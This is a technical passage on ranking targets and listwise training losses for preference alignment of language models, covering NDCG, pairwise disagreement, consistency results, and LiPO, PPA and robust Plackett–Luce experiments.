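$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{G_i}{\log_2(1+\hat r(i))}.$$

Z is the largest value the sum can take in any order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The loss is 1 − NDCG. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, allow any increasing gain function and any decreasing discount. The standard gain for a response with grade s is 2^s − 1.

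At K = 2, the first three losses all equal the pairwise error. With gains of 1 and 0, the NDCG loss is 0.369 times that error. So requiring a listwise bound to reduce to a pairwise one doesn't narrow the choice of loss.

The right error measure depends on how the ranking will be used. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses and developers keep the one with the highest score. Top-1 error fits this use because only first place counts, but it penalizes choosing a close second as much as choosing the worst response. If a near miss is almost as good, the average gain of the chosen response is a better measure. When the ranking is used to train a reward model, reinforcement learning will compare responses of every quality, so a reversal at the bottom of the list can mislead it too. Pairwise disagreement counts all reversals equally. Permutation error suits tasks that need the full ranking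 and where one mistake spoils the result. It is a strict measure even for short lists, because five responses have 120 possible orders.

### Five annotators

Suppose five annotators rank three responses to one prompt. Three annotators give the order A, B, C and two give B, C, A. The table shows the average result of each order the model could choose, with NDCG gains of 2, 1 and 0 for an annotator's first, second and third choices.

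| Model's order | Permutation error | Reversed pairs | Top-1 error | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.868 |
| A, C, B | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.818 |
| B, A, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.856 |
| C, A, B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.706 |
| C, B, A | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.716 |

The order A, B, C is best for permutation error and pairwise disagreement, and any order with A first is best for top-1 error. NDCG is highest for B, A, C, which none of the five annotators gave. Counting majorities favours A because three annotators rank it first, but the other two rank it last. B is never below second, so it has the higher average gain.

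The NDCG result also depends on the gains. If a first choice is worth g times as much as a second choice, A's average gain is 0.6g and B's is 0.6 + 0.4g, so A's is higher only when g is above 3. With grades of 2, 1 and 0, the standard formula gives gains of 3, 1 and 0, so g is exactly 3 and the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C tie. An NDCG bound is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states the gains.

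NDCG values are also high even for bad rankings. Against a single annotator, the exact reverse of the right order scores 0.620 and a random order averages 0.810. In the five-annotator data, the best and worst orders are only 0.19 apart, so a regret bound above 0.19 rules out no ranking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that standard NDCG tends to 1 for every ranking function as the list grows, if the items are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They also prove, under mild conditions, that the same one of two substantially different ranking functions still scores higher on almost all large datasets. NDCG can therefore compare two models on long lists even when both values are close to 1.

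All four targets have the same best order if rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model with distinct scores. Under such a model, moving the higher-scoring of two responses ahead of the other always makes an order more probable. Sorting by score therefore gives the most likely order, agrees with the majority on every pair, puts the most likely winner first, and ranks the responses by average gain. No Plackett–Luce model fits the five annotators, even approximately, because A would have to come first 60% of the time but always lose to C once B has been placed.

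### Why sorted scores miss pairwise disagreement

Duchi and colleagues study judgments that may cover only some pairs. Each judgment is a set of weighted arrows with no cycles, where an arrow from i to j means that i is better. The best order reverses the least total arrow weight on average. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in K.

Finding the best order under pairwise disagreement is NP-hard, so no convex loss can be consistent for pairwise disagreement unless P = NP. If such a loss existed, minimising it and sorting the scores would give the best order in polynomial time. An approximate minimum would be enough, because the target takes only finitely many values.

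The argument concerns growing lists, but preference data usually have short ones, and a computer can check all 24 orders of four responses almost instantly. *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, 2012) gives a proof that needs no assumption about P and NP and applies even at K = 3. The score vectors that come close to minimising a convex loss form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its members. Suppose two orders are tied for best but disagree about responses i and j. If the loss is consistent, both orders have score vectors in this set. Somewhere on the segment between those vectors, i and j have equal scores, and every way of breaking that tie must also give a best order.

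Some data violate this condition. In the paper's example for pairwise disagreement, a minority of judges rank A above B above C, and the rest say only that C beats A. If the split is 20 to 80, the best orders are B, C, A and C, A, B, which each reverse 0.4 pairs on average per judge. No set of tied scores can produce these two orders and no others. The same method excludes average precision and expected reciprocal rank, two other measures from web search.

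Complete rankings do not remove the problem. Suppose a third of annotators rank A > B > C, a third rank B > C > A, and a third rank C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each of the three orders that annotators gave reverses an average of 4/3 pairs per annotator, and each of the other three orders reverses 5/3.

On these data, a three-way tie minimises any convex loss that treats the responses alike, as standard preference losses do. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the data unchanged, so the score vectors (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a) all have the same average loss. Their mean is a tie, and by convexity its loss is no higher. Scores very close to a tie can sort the responses into the order A, C, B, which has a target regret of 1/3 of a pair, while the surrogate regret is as small as one likes. No bound can therefore hold with a Γ that tends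 to zero as the surrogate regret does. There is only one prompt, so the minimizability gaps are zero and H-consistency bounds fail too. The same is true when scores are limited to a range, provided that the model can produce every score vector within it.

A bound on pairwise disagreement that uses a symmetric convex loss and sorted scores must therefore either restrict the data or include an error term that training cannot remove, as the margin-shifted pairwise bound does.

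One natural restriction is to exclude cycles. Duchi and colleagues define a stricter low-noise condition. The lead of i over j is the average weight for i over j minus the average weight for j over i. The condition requires that whenever i leads j and j leads k, the lead of i over k is at least the sum of the other two leads. The best order is then easy to find, but they prove that the usual convex losses, which sum a function of the score difference over the arrows, can still miss it. Losses with a margin that depends on the arrow's weight can miss it too, so adding a margin to each pair, as the pairwise theory does, doesn't solve the problem in general.

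These theorems cover all weighted and incomplete judgments, but complete rankings behave differently. Even unanimous annotators violate the low-noise condition. If everyone ranks A, B, C in that order, every lead is 1, but the condition requires A to lead C by 2. The five-annotator data also fail the condition. A leads B by 0.2 and B leads C by 1, so A would have to lead C by 1.2, but its lead is 0.2. Where complete rankings do meet the condition, the pairwise logistic loss finds the right order. It sorts responses by their average number of pairwise wins, and under the condition, if i leads j, then i also does at least as well as j against every third response, so i has more wins. *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* (2012) argues that the low-noise result may not be conclusive because it depends on the assumptions.

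### How many outputs a target needs

A model could also produce more than one number per response. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, study how many are needed. The convex calibration dimension of a target is the smallest number of outputs per prompt for which some convex loss is consistent, where the rule for turning the outputs into a prediction can be chosen freely.

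For classification into n classes, they prove that the dimension is exactly n − 1. Permutation error treats each of the K! orders as a class, so it needs K! − 1 outputs. Top-1 error has K classes, one for each possible winner, so it needs K − 1. Scoring K responses provides K − 1 outputs, because only the differences between scores affect the order. Cross-entropy on the winner is a suitable loss. At its minimum, the softmax of the scores equals each response's probability of coming first, so the most likely winner has the highest score. Top-2 error on four responses has 12 classes, one for each ordered pair of top responses, so it needs 11 outputs.

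For pairwise disagreement, Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove a lower bound of K(K−1)/2 − 2 and an upper bound of K(K−1)/2. At K = 4, the length of UltraFeedback's lists, the lower bound is only 4, so it does not rule out a loss on four outputs. Their own method can raise the lower bound to match the upper bound. The lower bound depends on the number of independent ways in which the losses of two orders can differ. Swapping two neighbours in an order changes the loss on that pair alone, so there is one independent way for each pair, or K(K−1)/2 in total. The published bound is lower by 1 because it uses the rank of the loss matrix instead of this count, and by another 1 because it ignores that the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 is independent of the loss differences.

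| Target | Outputs needed | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | Can a convex loss on K sorted scores serve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | K − 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| NDCG | at most K | 3 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Pairwise disagreement | K(K−1)/2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Permutation error | K! − 1 | 5 | 23 | 119 | No |

The answers in the last column hold for all distributions. Better results are possible for special families of distributions. ListMLE, the loss based on the Plackett–Luce likelihood, has its own conditions for permutation error.

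A model with one output per pair of responses could estimate every preference probability and then search for the order with the fewest expected reversals. The search is trivial for four or five responses. But DPO and ordinary reward models score each response separately, so this approach would require a different kind of model.

### Why NDCG is within reach

For NDCG, the best order depends on only one number per response. Let u_i be the expected normalised gain of response i, that is, the average of G_i/Z over annotators. Then

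$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NDCG}] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{u_i}{\log_2(1+\hat r(i))}.$$

The discount shrinks down the list, so the sum is largest when the responses are sorted from highest to lowest u_i. In the five-annotator data, u is 0.456 for A, 0.532 for B and 0.152 for C, so the best order is B, A, C. Duchi and colleagues show that a loss is consistent for NDCG exactly when minimising it preserves this order. Squared loss on the normalised gains preserves it because the average gain minimises that loss.

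The normalisation is easy to get wrong. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, found that several commonly used losses are inconsistent for NDCG and showed how to make them consistent. Chaudhuri and Tewari (2016), in *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback*, list three inconsistent losses: squared loss on relevance grades, the hinge loss of RankSVM and the cross-entropy loss of ListNet.

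Training with squared loss on raw gains can favour the order with the lower average NDCG. For example, a lenient judge gives A a gain of 5 and B a gain of 3, and a strict judge gives A 1 and B 2. A has the higher average gain, 3 against 2.5, so squared loss puts A first. But the strict judge's gains have a smaller Z, so normalising gives them more weight, and average NDCG is higher with B first (0.946) than with A first (0.930). Dividing each judge's gains by that judge's Z before training corrects the error. With complete rankings and fixed gains, Z is the same for every judge, so the problem does not arise.

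Explicit bounds are available too. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2013), in *Calibration and Regret Bounds for Order-Preserving Surrogate Losses in Learning to Rank*, derive them for several widely used losses and measures like NDCG. For squared loss, the argument is short. Let d*_i be the discount factor of response i in the best order and d_i its discount factor in the model's order. Sorting by h makes the sum of d_i h_i as large as possible, so

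$$\sum_i (d_i^* - d_i)\,u_i \;\le\; \sum_i (d_i^* - d_i)(u_i - h_i) \;\le\; \lVert d^* - d\rVert\,\lVert u - h\rVert .$$

The left side is the NDCG regret, and the squared length of u − h is the surrogate regret t. The length of d* − d is greatest when the model reverses the best order, which gives Γ(t) = 0.71√t for three responses and 0.83√t for four. At K = 3, a surrogate regret of 0.01 therefore limits the NDCG regret to 0.071. This bound does not settle the open problem, because it assumes that the model can give any scores to the responses to each prompt. For a class of networks with bounded weights, that assumption fails when two responses are nearly identical, as it does at K = 2.

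Duchi and colleagues suggest combining several partial judgments of the same prompt into one graded list and training on that list. Their consistency results hold only when the number of judgments combined for each prompt grows without limit, but a typical preference dataset has one or a few per prompt.

*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) proves that a ranking measure has a consistent convex loss on K scores exactly when sorting by some expected utility is optimal for it, as it is for NDCG. Squared loss on that utility is then consistent too, although a more elaborate convex loss may learn from less data.

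Their list of suitable measures includes Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the squared differences between each response's places in the two rankings. It is a reasonable substitute for pairwise disagreement when the whole order counts. Sorting responses by average place gives the best order under this measure. For the five annotators, the average places are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, so the best order is again B, A, C.

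For the remaining targets, a consistent loss on sorted scores must be non-convex. One such loss is the average target error when the order is drawn from the Plackett–Luce model with the current scores. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that it is consistent for every ranking loss in their framework, but training may not reach its minimum. Any bounded loss of this kind whose slope is also bounded has bad local minima for a non-negligible set of distributions. In their simulations with expected reciprocal rank on eight items, the ranking error had several local minima for nearly 70% of randomly drawn distributions.

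For these targets, every optimal score function can jump between prompts even when preferences change gradually. A network whose scores change at a limited rate cannot reproduce such a jump. H-consistency regret compares the network only with the best achievable in its class, so a small regret could still leave many errors that a score function outside the class would avoid.

### Moving a guarantee from one measure to another

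It would save work if a bound for NDCG implied one for pairwise disagreement. When all annotators agree, bounding one error does bound some others. Top-1 error is at most the permutation error, which is at most the number of reversed pairs. If the number of reversed pairs averages 0.05, the other two errors are therefore at most 0.05.

Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, study such transfers between NDCG and AUC, the share of relevant–irrelevant pairs in the right order, for items that are either relevant or irrelevant. The factor that converts AUC regret into NDCG regret grows at least linearly with the length of the list, while the factor for the reverse conversion grows only logarithmically. They conclude that a good NDCG is the safer guarantee. On the MovieLens-1M film ratings, models trained with a pairwise loss and with the listwise ListNet loss had almost the same AUC,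 0.921, but ListNet had the higher NDCG over the top ten places, 0.243 against 0.235. This result comes from one dataset, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

The asymmetry reverses for lists as short as those in preference data. If one response in a list of K is relevant, putting it second lowers NDCG by 0.369 and AUC by 1/(K−1). The NDCG loss can therefore be 0.369(K−1) times the AUC loss, which is 1.1 times at K = 4 and 36.5 times at K = 100. In the other direction, the AUC loss is largest relative to the NDCG loss when the relevant response is last, at 1.76 times for K = 4 and 1.18 times for K = 100. (Pu and colleagues' formula gives 4.8 at K = 4, but no ranking of such a list reaches that value.) AUC is therefore the safer guarantee for lists of four or five responses, and NDCG is safer for lists of six or more.

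These transfers also need both measures to have the same best order. Pu and colleagues prove that they do when relevance is binary, but the best orders can differ when annotators give graded rankings that disagree. In the five-annotator data, the order B, A, C has no NDCG regret, but it has a regret of 0.2 reversed pairs on pairwise disagreement and 0.6 on permutation error. The order A, B, C has no regret on either of those targets, but it has an NDCG regret of 0.028. A bound for NDCG therefore implies nothing about pairwise disagreement without an assumption about how annotators disagree.

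## Choosing a listwise training loss

Developers can choose among several smooth losses for training on lists, and these losses penalise different mistakes. The choice therefore affects which target a bound can cover.

In the formulas below, h_1 to h_K are the model's scores for K responses, numbered from observed best to worst. Some losses also use a gain G_i for the quality of response i. The loss formula adds little to training time compared with computing the model's probability for every response, which must happen first. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, trained Mistral-7B for about 3.5 hours with two responses per prompt and for 11.7 to 12.9 hours with eight, whichever loss they used.

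### The formulas

The simplest listwise loss adds up the DPO loss over all pairs in the list:

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = \sum_{i<j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(h_i - h_j)}\big).$$

For each pair, a training step raises the better response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. The sum has K(K−1)/2 terms, or 28 for eight responses. Since each term concerns one pair, a margin like SA-DPO's is easy to add.

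The Plackett–Luce loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed ranking:

$$L_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{h_j} - h_k\Big].$$

Search researchers use the name ListMLE for the negative log-likelihood of a ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. With DPO's scores, this loss is the list form of DPO. At each position in the ranking, training raises the score of the response placed there and lowers the scores of those ranked below it, in proportion to their softmax probabilities. Once the responses are sorted by preference, the computation grows linearly with the number of responses, K.

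Stopping the sum after k stages gives a top-k loss. *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss for recommendation and product search, where users look mainly at the first few items and feedback on the rest is unreliable. Its method, KPO, sets k for each query by counting the candidates the model is confident about, and trains on small values of k first.

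With k = 1, only the winner matters, and the loss is log Σ exp(h_j) − h_1, the softmax cross-entropy. de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, connect this winner-only likelihood to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average of its group. ListNet extends the softmax loss to graded labels:

$$L_{\text{ListNet}} = \log \sum_{j} e^{h_j} - \sum_i q_i h_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j}.$$

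Training moves each response's softmax probability towards its share q_i of the total gain. The cost is again proportional to K.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, brought many of these losses from web search to language models. The method they recommend, LiPO-λ, uses LambdaLoss, which multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\hat r(i))} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\hat r(j))}\right|.$$

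Here r̂(i) is the position of response i in the model's current ranking. The weight is how much DCG, the sum in NDCG before normalisation, would change if the two responses swapped positions. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that differ in quality and include a response near the top of the list. The computation is of order K², as for the unweighted sum.

Other methods smooth NDCG itself. ApproxNDCG replaces the place of response j with 1 + Σ σ(α(h_i − h_j)), summed over the other responses, so that a response slightly ahead of j adds a little more than half a place. Permutative Preference Alignment, or PPA, smooths the sorting step. It builds a K × K matrix whose entry in row i and column j is roughly the probability that response j takes place i:

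$$\hat P_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left[\frac{(K+1-2i)\,h_j - \sum_k |h_j - h_k|}{T}\right].$$

The rows sum to 1 but the columns may not, so PPA rescales rows and columns in turn until both sum to nearly 1. It then multiplies the matrix by the gains, applies the usual discounts and maximises the result. A low temperature T brings this value close to true NDCG. For either method, the slope is largest for responses with similar scores and shrinks as their scores move apart. PPA's 50 rescaling rounds take about 37 milliseconds per list of eight, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for the pairwise comparisons, but this is small compared with the time the model takes. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also trains on a smoothed NDCG built from a soft permutation matrix.

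The most recent addition addresses unreliable rankings. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, suppose that a share ρ of the probability on the observed ranking could belong to any other ranking, and they train against the worst case:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed}) + \rho \max_{\text{orders}} L_{\text{PL}}.$$

The maximum is over K! orders, but Wu and colleagues prove that sorting the responses from lowest score to highest always attains it. The scores subtracted in L_PL have the same total in every order, so only the logarithms vary, and these are largest when the high-scoring responses stay unplaced for as long as possible. The computation therefore requires only one sort and two evaluations of the Plackett–Luce loss.

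### One list with two mistakes

Suppose judges rank four responses A, B, C and D, with gains of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The table shows each loss for these scores, after swapping only the scores of A and B, and after swapping only those of C and D.

| Loss | Correct order | A and B swapped | C and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over pairs | 1.242 | 2.242 | 2.242 |
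| Plackett–Luce | 1.161 | 1.923 | 2.161 |
| Top-2 Plackett–Luce | 0.848 | 1.610 | 0.848 |
| Softmax on the winner | 0.440 | 1.440 | 0.440 |
| ListNet | 1.107 | 1.274 | 1.274 |
| LambdaLoss | 0.439 | 0.783 | 0.560 |
| 1 − NDCG | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.015 |
| Robust Plackett–Luce, ρ = 0.1 | 1.761 | 2.447 | 2.661 |

The sum over pairs penalizes the two mistakes equally. ListNet does too, but only because the gains here fall in equal steps. With gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0, it would penalize the top swap four times as much as the bottom one. With the equally spaced gains, LambdaLoss penalizes the top swap 2.9 times as much as the bottom one, and the top swap lowers NDCG 5.3 times as much.

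The Plackett–Luce loss penalises a swap of the bottom two responses more than a swap of the top two. When A and B trade scores, the first-stage loss rises by 1, but B is then easier to pick in the second stage, which lowers the loss there by 0.24. A swap of the last two has no later stage to offset it. This complicates Wu and colleagues' explanation for some of their results, that early stages dominate the likelihood. With the original scores, a label that promotes D to first place raises the loss by 3.00, whereas one that demotes A to last place raises it by 5.50, although each label reverses three pairs. Demoting A raises the loss more because a strong response lowers the probability of the choice at every stage where it remains unplaced.

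At its usual setting of α = 25, ApproxNDCG matches the NDCG row to three decimals. But its slope at these scores is practically zero, so training could not correct either mistake. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by multiplying log-ratios by β = 0.1, so that a log-ratio lead of 1 counts as 0.92 of a place instead of a whole one.

### Which target each loss serves

The next table assumes complete rankings with fixed gains and a model that can assign any scores to each prompt's responses. The last column shows whether minimizing the loss always gives a best order for the target.

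| Loss | Convex in the scores | Target | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over pairs | Yes | NDCG with equal-step gains | Yes |
| Plackett–Luce | Yes | Permutation error | Under conditions on the data |
| Top-k Plackett–Luce, 1 < k < K | Yes | Top-k error | No |
| Softmax on the winner | Yes | Top-1 error | Yes |
| ListNet | Yes | NDCG with the same gains | Yes |
| LambdaLoss | No | DCG | No proof |
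| ApproxNDCG, PPA | No | NDCG | Yes, but training may not reach the minimum |
| Robust Plackett–Luce | Yes | Permutation error | No, even at K = 2 |

The first entry may be surprising, since a sum over pairs looks like a substitute for pairwise disagreement. Let w_i be the average number of responses that judges place below response i. Then the slope of the average loss with respect to h_i is

$$\hat w_i - w_i, \qquad \hat w_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(h_i - h_j).$$

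A higher score always means a higher ŵ_i, so the model sorts the responses by w_i when the loss is at its minimum. If the gain of a response is the number of other responses it beats, w_i is also its average gain, and sorting by w_i maximises NDCG. For the five annotators in the previous section, w is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Minimising the loss therefore gives the order B, A, C, while the order with the fewest reversed pairs is A, B, C.

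This argument also gives a rate. The curvature of the loss is at most K/4, so when the loss is t above its minimum, the vector of slopes has length at most √(Kt/2). The inequality that bounded NDCG regret for squared loss then applies with ŵ in place of the scores:

$$\text{NDCG regret} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert d^* - d \rVert}{Z}\sqrt{\frac{Kt}{2}}.$$

For four responses, the right side is at most 0.245√t, so a surrogate regret of 0.01 limits the NDCG regret to 0.025. For comparison, the worst order scores 0.386 below the best. At K = 2, the bound is 0.369√(2t), which is equivalent to the familiar pairwise bound √(2t) because NDCG regret is then 0.369 times the pairwise regret. Like the bound for squared loss, this one assumes unrestricted scores, so it doesn't settle the open problem.

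ListNet also sorts responses by average gain when rankings are complete and gains are fixed, because at its minimum each response's softmax probability equals its average target share. It can be inconsistent for NDCG when judges give different sets of gains, because it divides each gain by the judge's total, whereas NDCG divides it by the judge's highest possible DCG. Suppose 36% of judges give A, B and C gains of 3, 0 and 0, and the rest give 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Even though every judge's gains total 3, ListNet puts A first, whereas average NDCG is highest with A last. The top-k loss has no consistency guarantee even with fixed gains, because for k between 1 and K its target needs more outputs than one score per response.

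Squared losses also have guarantees, but fitting DPO's scores directly to labels can work poorly. Liu and colleagues tested a loss that fits each score h_i to a label between 0 and 1. Using their own reward model, they found that the trained model's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries only 49% of the time, compared with 89% for the sum over pairs. The scale of DPO's scores helps to explain the gap. With β = 0.05, a score of 0.5 requires a response to be e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as under the reference model. The trained model cannot reach that ratio for most of the responses it samples, because its probabilities must sum to 1.

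Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, offer a squared loss that avoids this problem. They expand the softmax loss around equal scores and keep the terms up to second order. Apart from a constant, one of the resulting losses is

$$L_{\text{RG}^\times} = -(h_1 - \bar h) + \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2,$$

where h̄ is the average score. Adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, so it suits DPO. A simpler version, RG², drops the interaction between scores and loses this property. Pu and colleagues prove that both are consistent for DCG when each item is either relevant or not, and that the DCG regret under RG² is at most a constant times √t.

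The theorem does not specify the constant, but it is easy to find when each label marks one response as the winner. Both losses are then minimized when h_i differs from a common level by K times the probability that response i wins. The DCG regret is at most ‖d* − d‖√(2t/K), or 0.58√t for four responses. DCG equals NDCG here because only one response is relevant. Pu and colleagues tested the losses on recommendation and link prediction, so how well the losses work for language models is still unknown.

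LambdaLoss is hard to analyze this way because its weights depend on the model's current ranking. The loss jumps when two responses change places, and it can increase even when the change corrects their order. In the example, suppose A and B both score about 1.5. The loss is 0.568 if B is slightly ahead, but 0.672 if A is slightly ahead, which is the correct order.

This matters most for a model with a limited score range. Suppose no two scores can differ by more than 0.1, and all judges rank the responses in the order A, B, C, D. Any scores in the correct order then have a loss of at least 2.37. Nearly tied scores in the order B, D, A, C have a loss of 1.76, because this order makes the weights smaller. A wrong ranking therefore has the lowest loss in the class, and no H-consistency bound on this loss can have a Γ that tends to zero. Training may still find the right order. The ranking changes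 only in jumps and has zero gradient between them, so the optimiser treats the weights as constants, and the gradient for each pair moves its scores in the right direction. Liu and colleagues cite a convergence proof for LambdaLoss, but convergence of the training procedure doesn't bound the ranking error.

The smoothed NDCG losses are also non-convex, but they have the right minimum. If PPA's rescaling runs to convergence, its matrix is a weighted average of true permutation matrices. The loss then cannot fall below 1 minus the best possible NDCG, and it approaches this value only as the matrix concentrates on orders that achieve the best NDCG. A response with a higher score always has a higher expected discount factor, so sorting by score gives one of those orders. A similar argument works for ApproxNDCG. At K = 2, with gains of 1 and 0, PPA's loss is 0.369σ(−Δh/T), a smooth step. Such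 bounded losses can have flat regions and bad local minima, which these arguments do not rule out.

Zhao and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments for NDCG. The first is that a DPO loss below log 2 guarantees the correct order for a pair but not for a longer list. With scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first, second and third responses, the average pairwise loss is 0.662, which is below log 2, but the last two responses are in the wrong order. A lower threshold does guarantee the correct order for a list. Every reversed pair has a loss of at least log 2, so if the losses for all pairs sum to less than log 2, no pair is reversed. For three responses, this means an average loss below 0.231.

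Their second claim, that NDCG training corrects more of the pairs that the reference model got wrong, does not follow from their assumptions. They assume that each method shifts log-ratios by a normally distributed amount, and that the shift for NDCG has a smaller mean and spread but a higher ratio of mean to spread. As a counterexample, the reference log-ratios could have a standard deviation of 2, and the shift could have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for NDCG, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for DPO. These numbers satisfy every assumption, but NDCG training would correct 37% of the wrong pairs and DPO 73%.

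The robust loss of Wu and colleagues is convex because it combines convex functions with positive weights. They prove that, when scores are linear in the parameters, training on fixed lists takes at most on the order of K²/ε² steps to come within ε of the lowest loss. When the model generates its own lists, the objective is no longer convex, and they prove only that training reaches a nearly stationary point, with a bound on the number of steps that grows roughly as K⁶. Neither theorem addresses ranking error.

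In fact, robustness costs the loss its consistency even for pairs. If a share η ≥ 1/2 of judges prefer y, the average robust loss at a score difference u ≥ 0 is

$$\eta(1-\rho)\,\log(1+e^{-u}) + \big[1 - \eta(1-\rho)\big]\log(1+e^{u}).$$

This is the ordinary logistic loss for a majority share of η(1 − ρ). When this share is 1/2 or less, the best choice is a tie. With ρ = 0.1, this happens whenever fewer than 55.6% of judges prefer y, and the order of the pair is then arbitrary. The resulting regret can reach ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.11, and any bound for this loss must include such a term. Developers may accept this regret if they consider near-even splits noise.

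### Gains from the loss and gains from longer lists

The early evidence for listwise losses comes from the LiPO experiments. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 770-million-parameter T5-large to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They sampled eight responses per prompt and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to compare every pair. They also used this reward model to select the best checkpoint and as one of the judges, so the results from a separate judge, PaLM 2, are more informative. PaLM 2 rated LiPO-λ's summaries above the reference texts 68.3% of the time, against 67.1% for both the sum over pairs and Plackett–Luce, with 95% margins of about one point each. The gap was clearer on conversations, where the rates were 47.9%, 44.8% and 43.3%, in the same order.

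Human raters also favoured LiPO-λ, choosing its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for the sum over pairs and 16% for Plackett–Luce. All three losses used the same lists of eight responses, so this advantage comes from the loss. Most losses improved when lists grew beyond two responses, but only LambdaLoss kept improving steadily. On lists of three that people had ranked directly, LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and the sum over pairs won 25.5%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 155.

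Zhao and colleagues ran a broader comparison. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they pooled the four original responses with five from a Llama 3 model and scored all nine with a reward model. They kept the two best, the two worst and four of the others. The table shows how often each of two judges preferred the trained models to their starting points. The first judge, a preference model, compared responses to 1,968 test prompts, and the second, GPT-4 Turbo, compared responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval.

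| Win rate (%) | Qwen2-0.5B, preference model | Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, preference model | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on best and worst only | 60.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| All pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| LambdaLoss | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5 | 58.2 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| PPA | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 |

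On Mistral-7B, going from one pair to all pairs adds 13 points with the first judge, while the five losses that use the full list are within 3.3 points of one another. Comparing the best response with each of the other seven did about as well as using all 28 pairs, so having more responses seems to matter more than the number of comparisons. The results only partly match LiPO's ordering, since LambdaLoss beats the sum over pairs on AlpacaEval for both models but not with the preference model.

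PPA's lead is small relative to the noise. On lists of two, the sum over pairs and the Plackett–Luce loss are the same function, yet the two Qwen runs scored 60.8% and 60.1%. That gap, 0.6 points before rounding, is larger than PPA's 0.4-point lead over all pairs on lists of eight. On Llama3.1-8B, PPA led all pairs by 1.4 points with the preference model and 1.7 on AlpacaEval, but trailed by 1.5 on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Human raters preferred PPA to DPO in 55% of comparisons. They judged 300 pairs across three match-ups, so if each match-up had 100, the 95% interval is about 45% to 65%.

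It is also unclear whether PPA's gains come from NDCG. Win rates fell when Zhao and colleagues lowered the temperature to bring the loss closer to true NDCG, and changing the gain formula made little difference. Removing the rescaling step cut the win rate measured by the first judge from 64.3% to 57.3%. Without that step, the matrix is no longer an average of permutations, and the loss can reward a response for occupying more than one position in the ranking.

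Wu and colleagues measured ranking accuracy directly, which is closer to what a consistency bound describes. They trained two Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses and compared the models' rankings with clean test rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs. They also corrupted the training labels, either by swapping the two neighbours with the closest grades or by promoting a lower-ranked response to first place. The corrupted rows below are for runs in which every training list had such an error.

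| Kendall's τ | DPO on one pair | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean labels | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, close neighbours swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, false winner | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean labels | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-8B, close neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
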